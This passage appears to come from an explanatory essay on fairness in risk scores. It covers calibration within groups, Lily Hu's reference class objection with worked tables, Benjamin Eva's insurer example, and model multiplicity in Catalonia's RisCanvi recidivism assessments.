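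The coins and the job applicants support opposite conclusions because each example assumes a different kind of equality. People with the same coin label have the same chance of heads in either room, so knowing the room adds no information. In the hiring example, equally qualified applicants have the same chance of passing, but sex still helps predict whether someone who passed is qualified. The disagreement is over whether an employer or a court should use that information. A decision maker who wants the most accurate score will use it, while one who thinks people should not suffer for their group's history may refuse and accept more mistakes. Better evidence about each applicant would reduce the conflict, because knowing the applicant's sex would then add less information.

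### The reference class problem

Lily Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that calibration within groups does not make a score "mean the same thing" for everyone, because every person belongs to many groups. Defenders of calibration within groups often claim that it does. Her example gives the outcome rates among people with a score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% risk. All eight groups are the same size.

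| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The outcome rate is 80% for black people, white people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It is also calibrated for each combination of race and age. But the rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a white woman aged 20, has a risk of 80% if a judge considers only her race or age, 67.5% if only her sex, and 70% if all three. Other information, such as her employment history, could change the figure again.

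Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A statistic about a group gives a person's own risk only if that group is the right one for judging that person, and calibration can't show which group that is. Multicalibration requires calibration in more groups but doesn't solve the problem, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group. For any other predictor, one could define a group of the people it gets wrong. A judge who already knew the right group for each defendant could look up that group's outcome rate and would not need to know whether the predictor was calibrated.

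Hedden's coins avoid the problem because each coin's label gives the true chance and the room is the only other thing anyone knows about a person. Hedden might reply that he is concerned only with unfairness that arises because of group membership. Hu answers that a statistic cannot show that someone's score is wrong because of one particular group membership, since that person also belongs to groups defined by age, sex and occupation.

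Hu's argument also affects comparisons of error rates and base rates. She discusses an example by the philosopher Benjamin Eva in which an insurer scores drivers by credit record alone, at 5% for good credit and 10% for bad. Among old drivers, the actual accident rates are 2.5% and 5%. Among young drivers, they are 3.75% regardless of credit record. At each score the accident rates differ by age, but in opposite directions, and Eva considers the scores fair because the differences cancel out. Hu disagrees because a young driver with bad credit gets twice the score of an equally risky young driver with good credit. If the insurer refused everyone scored at 10%, it would turn away young drivers with bad credit for no statistical reason.

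Hu's objection about the score also complicates Long's claim about thresholds. If a score of 8 means a 60% risk for black defendants as a group, some of them may have a real risk of 80% and others 40%. A shared threshold is then too harsh for some black defendants and about right for others. Still, a court that learns about the racial difference can make better estimates than one that still assumes 80% for everyone. Hu accepts that calibration may be valuable for reasons other than the supposed meaning of a score, and one good reason is that it helps find correctable errors like this.

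### Equally accurate models that disagree

The problem arises in practice with RisCanvi, a system that supports risk assessments of thousands of prisoners a year in Catalonia. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies this case. Castillo (2026), one of the researchers, writes in a post that models with similar accuracy can assess the same prisoners' risk differently.

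Both models can be calibrated, as an invented example shows. Four hundred prisoners fall into four equal groups, according to whether they have many past convictions and whether they have broken prison rules. The first model uses only convictions, and the second uses only conduct in prison.

| | Real reoffending rate | First model | Second model | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many convictions, broke rules | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
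| Many convictions, kept rules | 40% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Few convictions, broke rules | 40% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Few convictions, kept rules | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

On both models, half of the people who score 50% reoffend, as do 30% of those who score 30%. The models are equally accurate, and if the four groups are equally common in every race, both are calibrated within races. But with a threshold of 40%, a prisoner with many convictions and good conduct is high-risk on the first model and low-risk on the second, and officials can't use calibration to choose between these results.

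Such disagreement may be less common in practice than in this example, where it affects half of the prisoners. The RisCanvi researchers built a set of models simple enough for people to read and more accurate than the existing system. They found that models with very different structures did not necessarily make very different predictions, so the choice of model may matter for only a small share of prisoners.

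For those prisoners, the researchers propose using the lowest risk estimate from any of the models, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. They argue that this suits a punitive setting, where an overestimate harms the prisoner. The same rule would be harder to defend if a high score brought extra help.

In the invented example, the lower of the two models' scores is no longer calibrated, because 60% of the people who score 50% reoffend, as do 33% of those who score 30%. With the threshold still at 40%, using the lower score instead of either model alone reduces the number of people labelled high-risk from 200 to 100. The false positive rate falls from 42% to 17%, but the false negative rate rises from 38% to 63%. This is much the same effect as raising the threshold, and officials would need the same justification, that wrongly holding a prisoner back is worse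 than wrongly trusting one.

Under this policy, officials would judge different prisoners by different models. However, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* points to an advantage over averaging the models or choosing one at random: each prisoner's rating still comes from a single scoring system that people can read.
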